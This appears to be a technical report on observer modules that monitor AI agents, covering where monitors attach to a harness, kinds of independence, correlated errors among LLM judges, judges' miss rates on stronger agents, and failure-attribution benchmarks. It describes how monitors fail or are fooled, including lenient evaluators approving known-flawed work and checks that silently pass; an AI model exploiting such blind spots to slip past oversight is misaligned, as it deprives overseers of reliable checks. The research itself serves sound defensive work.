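# Separate observer modules for diagnosing failures in AI agents: architecture, independence and coordination overhead

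## What a separate observer module is and where it can be attached

An observer module is a component that developers add to an AI agent to check what the agent did or produced and decide whether something has gone wrong. More ambitious designs also report what went wrong and at which step. An observer can be a language model with a reviewing prompt or an ordinary program, such as a test runner or a rule that counts repeated commands. An agent can also check itself, which takes far less engineering, so a separate observer is worth adding only if it catches enough extra mistakes to justify the added tokens, time and complexity.

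### The loop, the harness and the trajectory

An agent, in this sense, is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop of reasoning, calling tools and reading the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model responds with a tool call, such as a shell command, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before that happens, and its main product is often the code it has edited along the way.

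The harness is the software around the model that manages its context, tools, execution and stopping, and any observer has to attach to it. The harness itself can also fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of 58 failed runs of the multi-agent system Magentic-One. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and in 25 of those the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. An observer that looks only for an agent at fault will misdiagnose such a run.

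A trajectory is the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, actions and results in one run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) divides each step into the agent's reasoning, the action it proposes, the action it takes and what the environment returns. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) writes the whole run as τ = (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ), where each a is a model call, tool call or control action and each o is something the agent can read. An observer that works while the agent is still running has only the part of this sequence up to some step t, and must judge it without knowing how the run ends.

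### Why the cause comes long before the symptom

Wang and colleagues borrow three terms from the engineering of dependable computers. A fault is a candidate cause, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a violation of what the task required. In an agent, many steps can separate the fault from the failure, because each new step builds on the text of the earlier ones. Huo and colleagues describe a wrong decision at step 7 that becomes visible only at step 50.

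*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay between error and visible sign in 1,184 failed runs by coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with automatic tests. A language model drafted labels for each run, and two people checked every one. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. Half were past recovery by about step 12, meaning the agent never got back on course afterwards, and the first visible sign typically came at about step 16. In one run, the agent tried at step 2 to move into a code repository. The command failed silently, the agent took the empty output for success, and it built an entire website in the wrong directory. The first visible sign came at step 23, when the version-control program failed to stage the files.

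The record often holds a warning well before that point. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, nearly all from question-answering systems, and found evidence against the error in 68 of them before the failure appeared. Agents acted on it in seven. In 41 runs, an agent had the contrary evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. A language model annotated the runs without a human agreement check, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the results suggest that an observer could catch many errors by reading material the agent has already collected.

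### Detection, diagnosis and intervention

Detection means noticing that a run has failed or is failing, diagnosis means saying where and why, and intervention means acting on the diagnosis. *ResonAct* (2026), a monitoring design for multi-agent systems, has a separate stage for each. A stable failure signal triggers a language model, which interprets recent messages and tool results. A decision component then determines whether to intervene, which agent or tool to target, what guidance to give, and whether to allow a retry. The diagnosis is an interpretation of the evidence, not an established root cause.

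The stages should be kept separate because a system can succeed at one and fail at the next. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29, but no response in any run fully removed the bad state. Typically the agent made a new plan but kept the false belief that had spoiled the old one. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) concludes that detection is worthwhile only if something acts on it. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that acting also has risks, since automatic blocking can interrupt legitimate work and a delayed intervention can let harm continue.

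The idea of a monitoring level above an acting level comes from psychology. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divided human thinking about memory into an object-level, which learns and recalls, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object-level. The meta-level monitors the object-level by receiving information from it, and controls it by sending back information that changes what it does. Nelson and Narens treated monitoring and control as logically independent, and sketched a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no control over it. An observer in shadow mode fits this description because it runs on live traffic but its verdicts have no effect. Upreti and colleagues apply the two levels to language-model agents and argue that most current designs lack a meta-level, since the usual reflect-and-retry loops revise a local answer without regulating the whole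 run.

In the psychological account, both levels belong to one person, whose monitoring can be very inaccurate. Nelson and Narens recount an experiment in which students studied each item until they felt sure they would recall it perfectly, but then recalled only 49% on the test. Adding a monitoring level to an agent therefore doesn't guarantee accurate monitoring. Accuracy depends a lot on when the monitor checks the agent and what it shares with the agent.

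### Four places to attach an observer

Commercial harnesses already provide the attachment points an observer module needs. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, lists "hooks" at the start and end of a session, when the agent stops, and before and after nearly every tool call. At each hook, a developer's program receives a description of the event and can return a decision.

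An observer that works after the run has the complete trajectory and usually the outcome. Diagnosis is easiest at this point, but it comes too late to prevent anything in that run. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a post-run observer that turns the trace of a failed run into a dependency graph, marks the anomalous regions and passes a compact packet of evidence to a language model. The model works backwards to a root cause and a turning point, then writes recovery hints for the next attempt.

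A completion gate holds the work for checking when the agent tries to finish. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of check: the harness can send the same agent back to review its own work, or it can call in a critic, a separate model that reviews the work and returns findings for the agent to act on. The paper uses "completion gate" only for the first and calls the second "independent review", but both happen before the work is accepted. A critic at the gate can examine and run the finished product and keep a bad result from reaching the user, but it cannot undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email earlier in the run.

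To stop an individual action, the observer has to block inside the loop. The harness pauses, usually just before a tool call, and waits for the observer's verdict. Each check delays the run, and the observer has to judge the action before its consequences exist. OpenAI's guide to guardrails, its term for automatic checks on an agent's inputs and outputs, recommends blocking checks where starting the main agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel checks where speed matters more than avoiding wasted work.

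An asynchronous observer runs beside the agent without making it wait. In *Wink* (2026), a system for coding agents, the harness launches the observer every k steps and continues running the agent. After each action, it checks for a result and adds any guidance to the agent's conversation as a reminder. The observer reads the same kind of prefix as a blocking one, but the agent has moved on by the time the advice arrives. How much this delay matters depends on how long errors stay correctable. Zhao and colleagues report a median of one step between the decisive error and the point of no return, although 44% of runs left three steps or more. They also tested a separate model on partial trajectories, and it flagged fewer than one failure in ten before the point of no return. These figures suggest that an asynchronous observer will often confirm a failure that can no longer be prevented, though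 it may still save the agent from wasting further steps.

### Four senses of independence

People who call an observer "independent" may mean any of four things, and a designer can choose each without the others.

- *A fresh context.* The observer starts without the agent's conversation, so the agent's earlier reasoning does not steer it. A new call to the same model is enough.
- *A different model.* The observer runs on a model with different training, in the hope that its blind spots differ too. How far they do differ is a matter for measurement, since separate models also make some of the same mistakes.
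- *Different evidence.* The observer reads or gathers facts that the agent did not hand over. It might open the original requirements, run the program or query the database.
- *Separate authority.* The observer cannot edit the work, and the agent cannot edit the verdict.

Real designs combine these in different ways. The critic that Zhang and colleagues tested has a fresh context, access to the live workspace for its own checks, and no permission to modify the deliverable. It runs on Qwen3.7-Plus for all seven coding models whose work it checks, two of which are also Qwen models. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) require a verdict to come from a component distinct from the one that produced the work. They prefer a separate model but also count a second call with restricted input as distinct. In their pilot, the judges were the same model as the worker, which they list among the points to repair.

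Anthropic's account of a harness for building whole applications describes an evaluator that had unusually good evidence because it clicked through the running program as a user would. However, the evaluator was Claude, and so was the agent whose work it judged. In early runs it identified real problems, then decided they were minor and approved the work. The engineer who built it found that separating the evaluator from the coding agent did not by itself remove this leniency, but that a standalone evaluator was much easier to tune towards scepticism than the agent that wrote the code.

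So a separate role does not imply an independent model or independent evidence. A prompt that calls the model a strict reviewer changes only one item on the list, the model's instructions.

An observer's authority also depends on whether the agent can ignore a verdict that it cannot edit. Afoud and Wu ask for a controller to enforce the verdict, so that the agent cannot proceed past a rejection. Writing about reviews in general in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) similarly distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the rejected action remains possible, from an effective gate, which changes what the system can do next.

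### An example: the outdated specification

Suppose a shop asks a coding agent to connect its refund page to a payment provider, following the provider's specification. At step 2 the agent lists the documentation folder, which holds versions 1 and 2 of the specification. At step 3 it opens version 1, which uses dollars, although the current version 2 uses cents. The agent then writes tests that require a $25 refund to be sent as the number 25, as version 1 specifies. It writes the code, and at step 12 every test passes, but in production the provider will treat the 25 as cents and refund only $0.25.

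The table takes several observers that might review this work at the completion gate.

| Observer at the gate | What it compares the work with | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Test runner | The agent's own tests | Approves |
| The agent, asked to check again | Its context, which contains version 1 | Approves |
| Same model in a fresh context, given the code and version 1 | Version 1 | Approves |
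| Different model, given the code and version 1 | Version 1 | Approves |
| Critic that also reads the trajectory | Version 1, plus the folder listing from step 2 | May catch the error, if it notices the newer file |
| Critic that receives version 2, or sends a trial refund to the provider's test server | The provider's current behaviour | Catches the error |

The test runner approves because deterministic checks pass any work that is wrong in a way their rules do not express, which Afoud and Wu state as a general limit of such checks. Replacing the model does not help either, because the agent's reasoning from version 1 was sound and a better model with the same document would reach the same conclusion. Only new evidence changes the verdict. A fresh context can even hurt if it removes the folder listing that would have revealed the mistake.

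Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern with their separate monitor. When it had only the task's name, the monitor caught 38% of environment errors, such as a blocked installation, which show in the agent's behaviour. Adding the task's requirements raised that to 42%. For failures that consist of neglecting a requirement, the same addition raised the detection rate from 3% to 22%. The right document therefore helps, but detection remains unreliable. In the refund case, the monitor would have gained nothing if the developer had given it version 1 as the requirement.

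Where the observer is attached affects how much of the damage remains. A blocking check at step 3 could stop the error before any code existed, but only if its rule compared document versions. A check for dangerous actions would let the step through, since reading a file is harmless. An asynchronous observer with version 2 might start at step 5 and report at step 8, when the agent has already written its tests. The critic at the gate catches the mistake at step 12, but the tests and code then have to be rewritten. If the observer runs only afterwards, customers may already have received 25 cents, although its report could still lead someone to delete the old file.

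The agent has a full set of passing tests and a document that appears to support them, so it may dismiss the observer's finding even if the finding is correct. An observer that only advises depends on uptake, which means the agent changing its behaviour in response to a finding.

### What an observer can cost

The most visible overhead is token use. Huo and colleagues note that a long trajectory can exceed a hundred thousand tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. An observer that repeatedly reads the whole trajectory processes all of those tokens each time, and the agent then uses more tokens on revision. The observer also adds delay whenever the agent has to wait for it. Anthropic's evaluator browsed live web pages before scoring them, and full design runs took up to four hours.

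The harm from false alarms is harder to estimate. When an observer rejects correct work, the agent tries to fix a problem that does not exist and may break something. A blocking observer can also stop a legitimate run. The false alarm rate matters more as the agent improves, because a larger share of the work under review is correct.

Developers also have to integrate the observer by adding hooks, setting permissions and choosing what it may read, and then tune it. At Anthropic, tuning meant reading the evaluator's logs, finding verdicts that differed from the engineer's own, and rewriting the prompt, over several rounds.

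Finally, the observer itself can fail. Jarmak distinguishes a checker that fails to run properly on the right piece of work from one that runs properly but judges badly. The evaluator that approved work with known problems is an example of the second. OpenAI's documentation for its Guardrails library describes an example of the first. If a check cannot execute, for instance because a developer mistyped the name of the model behind it, the library by default reports that the check found nothing wrong and lets the run continue. Developers have to turn on a strict mode to get an error message instead.

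## How often an observer and an agent make the same mistake

An observer helps only when the agent is wrong and the observer notices. The share of tasks that end in an undetected failure is therefore:

undetected failures = agent's error rate × observer's miss rate on that agent's errors

The second factor is a conditional miss rate, the share of this agent's errors that this observer accepts. Developers are more likely to know a general miss rate, measured on faulty work from many sources, and the two rates can differ greatly.

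Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks, and an observer misses 20% of failures in a general test. If the observer also misses 20% of this agent's failures, 6% of all tasks end in an undetected failure (0.30 × 0.20). Now suppose the observer cannot detect half of the agent's failures, perhaps because both models learned the same outdated programming interface. Those failures account for 15% of tasks. The observer also misses 20% of the other half, which adds 3%. In total, 18% of tasks fail undetected, three times the rate calculated from the general test. The conditional miss rate, which is the share of the agent's failures that the observer misses, is 60%.

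A high conditional miss rate can mean that the observer is lenient and accepts a lot of wrong work from any agent, or that it shares a blind spot with the agent it checks. A stricter prompt may fix leniency, but a shared blind spot requires a different model or new evidence. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, separates the two by comparing how often a model accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts other models' wrong answers. The comparison adjusts for how lenient each checking model is in general and how readily checkers accept each answering model's errors. If a model still accepts its own errors more often after these adjustments, the difference is not explained by general leniency, though it may come from a familiar answer style as well as from a shared blind spot.

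*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models too readily accepted wrong solutions that they or other models in their family (the same developer's line) had written. One comparison covered 24 solver-checker pairs within a family and 108 across families. Checkers let through more wrong answers when their own solutions were more like the solver's. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking themselves and most from a checker of another family. A checker's overall accuracy did not reliably predict how much it improved the solver's results, as one would expect if the conditional miss rate matters more than the general one.

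### Nine judges and two effective votes

A developer who worries about one observer's blind spots might add more observers. How much they add depends on error correlation, the degree to which two models are wrong on the same cases beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. A correlation of 0 means that one model's errors give no information about the other's, and 1 means that both are wrong on exactly the same cases. If n judges have a mean pairwise correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as this number of independent votes:

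effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey statistics, where people from the same household or town tend to give similar answers. Nine judges count as nine independent judges when r = 0 and as only one when r = 1. The effective number of judges cannot exceed 1/r, however many a developer adds.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine LLM judges, which are language models that evaluate items or other systems' outputs. The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The sample was hard because Kohli deliberately included as many pairs on which people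 disagreed a lot as pairs on which they mostly agreed. The judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

The mean correlation across the 36 pairs of judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, effective votes. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If the judges had made mistakes independently at the same error rates, all nine would have been right on about 29 items and all nine wrong on fewer than one.

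All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. On 22 of these they disagreed with each other, which would have alerted someone to a problem. On the other 29 they all chose the same wrong label. The judges were unanimous on 319 items in total, so their unanimous answers were wrong about 9% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges.

Majority voting was barely more accurate than the best single judge, with 72.0% of items right compared with 71.8%. Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns reached about 94%. The gap could arise because some items are hard for every judge. To test this, Kohli let the simulated error rates vary with how much the human annotators had disagreed, which explained only 7% of the gap, or 13.5% with a finer division into ten levels. Difficulty may explain more than that, because items can be hard for language models without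 dividing people. The cause makes little difference to a developer, because a failure that every judge finds hard to spot still goes undetected.

The result was similar on two other sets of sentence pairs and on a task of choosing the better of two responses, with 2.0 to 2.5 effective votes each time. Rewording the prompt barely changed it. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their mistakes more alike, raising the correlation from 0.391 to 0.456.

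Effective votes measure how much information a panel's votes contain, not the share of failures the panel catches. A developer could stop the agent whenever any judge objects, instead of following the majority. That would catch more failures but also produce more false rejections, which are verdicts that correct work is wrong. On Kohli's items, at least one judge was wrong 710 times out of 1,000.

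### Capability, developer and architecture

The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60). Pairs from the same family were only 0.047 more correlated on average than pairs from different families. Two larger studies from 2025 suggest this is because capable models tend to make the same mistakes regardless of who built them.

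*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This measure suits an observer that solves the task itself and compares answers, because two different wrong answers still produce a disagreement. The study used published answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard. On Helm, when both models were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face set, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

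Kim and colleagues then estimated how this agreement varies with the features of a pair:

| Feature of the pair | Change in agreement, Hugging Face | Change in agreement, Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

A shared developer or architecture matters, but accuracy matters too, and on Helm it matters much more. These features explained 34% of the variation between pairs on the Hugging Face set and 61% on Helm, so much of the variation can't be predicted from descriptions of the models. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

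Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Simple agreement is misleading, since two independent models that are each 90% accurate are both right on 81% of questions by chance. Their metric, called CAPA, removes this effect:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

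Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities each model assigns to all the options. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means that observed agreement equals chance agreement, and higher scores mean more similar mistakes.

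Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty did not explain the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary check suggested that changing the architecture may not be enough to make mistakes more diverse.

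Goel and colleagues also tested how similarity between models affects judging. Nine judges marked other models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without seeing the solutions. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because better models deserve higher scores and also resemble good judges more. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

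Some of the apparent convergence may come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. Some wrong options are nearly right, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and accurate models may favour them. Neither study varied similarity while holding everything else fixed, so the link between similarity and lenient judging is a correlation. Still, the evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that a model from another company will make different mistakes.

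### Does a different family shrink the blind spot?

If models from different families have less correlated errors, even slightly, one might expect a mixed pair to miss fewer failures. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why the gain can be very small. They study what they call false agreement, where two models both accept the same false claim. If the first model accepts a share p₁ of all false claims, the second accepts a share p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

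false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that two independent models would have, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If the first model is the agent and the second is its observer, dividing the result by p₁ gives the conditional miss rate.

The agent in the table is invented and accepts 30% of a set of false claims. The observers' error rates are also invented, but the two non-zero correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured across families (0.26) and within them (0.36).

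| Observer | False claims it accepts | Correlation with agent | Claims both accept | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 20% | 0 | 6.0% | 20% |
| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 10.8% | 36% |
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 12.6% | 42% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 7.9% | 26% |

Switching model families lowers the undetected error rate by less than two percentage points, while halving the observer's error rate lowers it by almost five, even with the higher correlation. The case at the start of this section, where 18% got through, would require a correlation of about 0.65.

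The measured results follow the same pattern. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five sets of true and false claims. They measured each model's judgement with a text verdict and a probe. The text verdict was the probability the model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true. The probe was a simple classifier they trained to predict truth from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing the claim. Probes are interesting because activations may contain information that never reaches the model's text, and two models could give the same answer for different internal reasons.

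The text verdicts leaned heavily towards "Yes", which inflates agreement on false claims, so Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the thresholds until both methods accepted equally many claims. Pairs of text verdicts then both accepted 13.3% of the false claims, compared with 9.1% for pairs of probes. Nearly all of this difference came from the probes' higher accuracy. The rate expected if errors were independent was 9.3% for text verdicts and 5.4% for probes, while correlation added a similar amount to each (4.0 and 3.7 percentage points). The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the text verdicts (0.28 against 0.25). The comparison favours the probes because they had labelled training examples, which the text verdicts lacked. Probes also require access to a model's weights.

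Pairing probes from different families, rather than the same family, lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9% against 8.4%). False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer choosing an observer would learn far more by measuring the particular pair than by checking that the two models have different makers. On average, disagreement from the other probe exposed only about 40% of the errors made by the better probe in a pair.

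That measurement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this by using pairs of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models each accept both claims, they must share at least one error, whichever claim is true. Counting these cases gives a guaranteed minimum for the number of shared errors. The count misses every case where both models accept the false claim and consistently reject the true one, and a well-trained checker mostly makes that kind of error. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of text verdicts agreed on was false, but the method could certify only 2% to 11%.

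They also trained a detector to find the false agreements. Within a dataset, it ranked a false agreement above a genuine one 82% of the time, but on datasets it had not seen, it did so only 64% of the time. Reading both models' activations worked no better than reading those of the better single model. A more accurate truth probe outperformed the detector, which again suggests that an observer's accuracy matters more than its difference from the agent.

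### What fixed questions leave out

Apart from the judging test by Goel and colleagues, the studies above mostly compare two models' answers to the same short question. A long agent run differs in ways that could raise or lower the rate of shared mistakes.

An observer may have better evidence than the agent used, as the critic did when it received version 2 of the specification in the refund example. In the fixed-question studies, both models work from the same text, so these studies cannot show this advantage. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reader of the unused evidence would have found the error in 70 of their 95 failed runs. That figure is encouraging but uncertain, because it rests on a language model's annotations and nobody reran the agents with such a reader.

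However, an observer usually reads the agent's work, often with an explanation attached, and a persuasive but wrong argument could lead it to the same conclusion. Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims, and they say that errors may correlate more when one model judges text the other generated. Kohli also warns that the correlation may differ for code review.

An observer may have dozens of chances to notice a mistake during a run, but if it misses the mistake at step 10 because it lacks some fact, it will probably miss it at step 20 as well. So a correlation measured on single answers can't be converted into the chance of catching an error somewhere in a run. None of these studies measure whether an observer could find the faulty step.

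The models in these studies are older than those now in use. Goel et al. and Kim et al. used models available by early 2025, and Kohli's panel still included GPT-4o. More capable models have tended to make more similar mistakes, which gives some reason to expect at least as much overlap today, but this is an extrapolation.

### The same judge with a different agent

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) comes closer to real agent work and measures the conditional miss rate directly. Li collected the patches (code changes) that 35 versions of a coding agent produced for 250 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses each project's own tests to check whether a patch works. All 35 used the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, mostly with different models. Each solved between 20% and 78% of the issues. Three judges then read each issue and patch and decided, without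 running any code, whether the patch solved the issue.

| Judge | Median share of failed patches accepted | Range across the 35 agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% |

Each judge's miss rate varied enormously between agents, even though the judges and their instructions stayed the same. A developer would therefore learn very little about a particular agent from a single miss rate for "GPT-6 Sol as a code reviewer".

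The judges missed more failures from better agents. Agents that solve more issues also fail on a different, probably harder set, so Li compared failed patches for the same issue. Even then, the correlation between an agent's success rate and how often judges accepted its failed patches was 0.76 to 0.87, depending on the judge. Judges accepted failed patches from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. They also accepted correct patches from the stronger agents more often, but by a smaller margin, so they were worse at telling those agents' correct patches from their failed ones. In a follow-up with eight configurations of another coding harness, OpenHands, the average correlation was 0.94. This extends the finding to another harness but not to new tasks, because the follow-up used the same 250 issues.

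This may be because a stronger agent's failures look more convincing to any reader, rather than because judge and agent share a blind spot. On a separate set of web-browsing runs, Li checked whether judges favoured agents from their own model family. One judge accepted more of the failures from its own family, while another accepted fewer. The agent's final message did not explain the misses either. In a randomised test, adding it to the patch changed the acceptance of failed patches by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero.

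The tests can be wrong, so some "failed" patches may be acceptable. Another model, given the project maintainers' own solution, disputed the test result for 23% of a sample of failed patches that most judges had accepted. These disputes were no more common for strong agents, so they don't explain the trend, and adjusting for them lowered the judges' average miss rates by only two to four percentage points. No human had yet reviewed the patches.

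### What happens after an update

Because the miss rate depends on the agent, updating the agent can make a well-tested observer miss more failures, even if the observer is unchanged. In another invented case, the old version of an agent solves 50% of its tasks, and the observer accepts 40% of its failures. The new version solves 60%, but its failures are more convincing and the observer accepts 60% of them. Undetected failures rise from 20% of tasks (0.50 × 0.40) to 24% (0.40 × 0.60), even though the agent solves more tasks.

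The judge also exaggerates the improvement. It accepts 65% of the old version's work and 78% of the new version's, a gain of 13 points when the true gain is 10. A developer might try to correct for the judge's known errors using the standard formula:

corrected success rate = (share accepted − share of failures accepted) / (share of correct work accepted − share of failures accepted)

With the error rates from the old version, the formula gives (78 − 40) / (90 − 40), or 76%. The apparent gain is now 26 points, and the correction has made the estimate much worse. This happens because the formula divides any change in the judge's behaviour by the gap between its two acceptance rates, and a small gap magnifies the change.

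Li found the same thing in real data. Across 20 pairs of old and new versions and three judges, the uncorrected estimates of the change in success rate were off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting them with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points and made the estimate worse in 59 of the 60 comparisons. The uncorrected estimates could still be far off in individual cases. After one update to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rate fell by 0.4 points on the tests, but rose by 8.0 points when judged by GPT-5 mini and 9.6 points when judged by GPT-6 Sol.

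An update can also increase false rejections. In a separate comparison of two customer-service agents on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated conversations, GPT-6 Sol rated the GPT-4o agent 17.8 points higher than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent on retail tasks. The benchmark's own check, which is based on the final state of the shop's database, scored the GPT-4o agent 9.0 points lower. The written policy told agents not to call a tool and message the customer in the same turn. The Claude agent broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-6 Sol often cited the violation when rejecting its successful work, while the database check did not count it. GPT-6 Sol was arguably right about the policy. If a new agent acquires a habit like this, its developer has to decide whether the habit counts as a failure before a miss rate can be very informative.

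Teams often monitor a judge by repeatedly testing it on the same labelled examples. Li points out that this can reveal a change in the judge but not a problem caused by the new agent's work, because the examples include none of that work. The alternative is to run both versions of the agent on a random sample of tasks and establish the true outcomes with tests or expert review. Li suggests 40 tasks as a rough minimum for a valid comparison, but detecting a small improvement takes many more. With a pool of 300 tasks and a five-point difference between versions, about 200 tasks are needed, even with the judge's help.

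## Tests of whether an observer can find the step that went wrong

When a judge rejects a patch, the developer learns that something is wrong but not where the agent made the mistake. Failure attribution is the task of identifying the step that caused a run to fail and, if there are several agents, which one was responsible. Nearly all tests of this task take place after the run, when diagnosis is easiest, and use logs from runs that researchers already know failed.

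### Defining the step that went wrong

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition from which most later work starts. Let Z(τ) = 1 if a trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed trajectory, pick a mistaken action at step t and replace it with a correct one. Everything before t stays the same, and the later actions change so that they are correct too. If τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the repaired trajectory, the mistake is decisive when

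Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

Several mistakes in one run can meet this condition, so the target is the earliest:

t* = min { t : the mistake at step t is decisive }

Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the observer names exactly t*. Agent accuracy is the share in which it names the agent that acted at t*. In the refund example, t* is step 3, where the agent opened the outdated specification. An observer that blamed the faulty tests would score zero, though a developer might still find its answer useful.

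High agent accuracy is much easier to achieve than high step accuracy, because an observer can name the right agent but the wrong step. Agent accuracy is meaningless when there is only one agent, and in a team an observer can score better by guessing the agent that fails most often.

### Who&When and its three methods

The same paper introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs from failed runs on questions that require web searches and other tools. For 126 of them, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a new team of GPT-4o agents for each question, and no run lasted more than ten steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and ran from 5 to 130 steps.

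Three experts divided the logs. For each log, they recorded the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason, and flagged any answer they were unsure of. They discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, then checked samples of each other's work. The labelling took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues then tried three ways of getting GPT-4o to do the same job:

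- *All at once.* The model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- *Step by step.* The model reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- *Binary search.* The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step remains.

The table gives the results when the model was not given the correct answer to the original question. The token counts are for the long logs.

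| Method | Agent accuracy, short / long logs | Step accuracy, short / long logs | Tokens per log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% / 12.0% | 19.1% / 4.2% | none |
| All at once | 51.1% / 53.4% | 13.5% / 3.5% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 26.0% / 32.8% | 15.3% / 8.8% | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 30.1% / 36.2% | 16.6% / 6.9% | 34,659 |

On the short logs, all three methods were worse at finding the step than a random guess. Reading the whole log helped the model identify the agent at fault, probably because it could compare all the agents' behaviour. Going step by step worked best on the long logs but used five times as many tokens. A combined method first identified an agent from the whole log, then checked only that agent's steps. It reached 12.3% step accuracy on the long logs, using about 149,000 tokens. On logs of more than 90 steps, every method's step accuracy was close to zero.

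### Scores in 2026

Those results are for GPT-4o, and newer models do far better with little more than a prompt. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests several models released in 2026 on Who&When logs. Other papers introduce special-purpose methods. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentScope, which converts a log into a structured graph before judging it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOAP, which scores steps using a model's internal activations.

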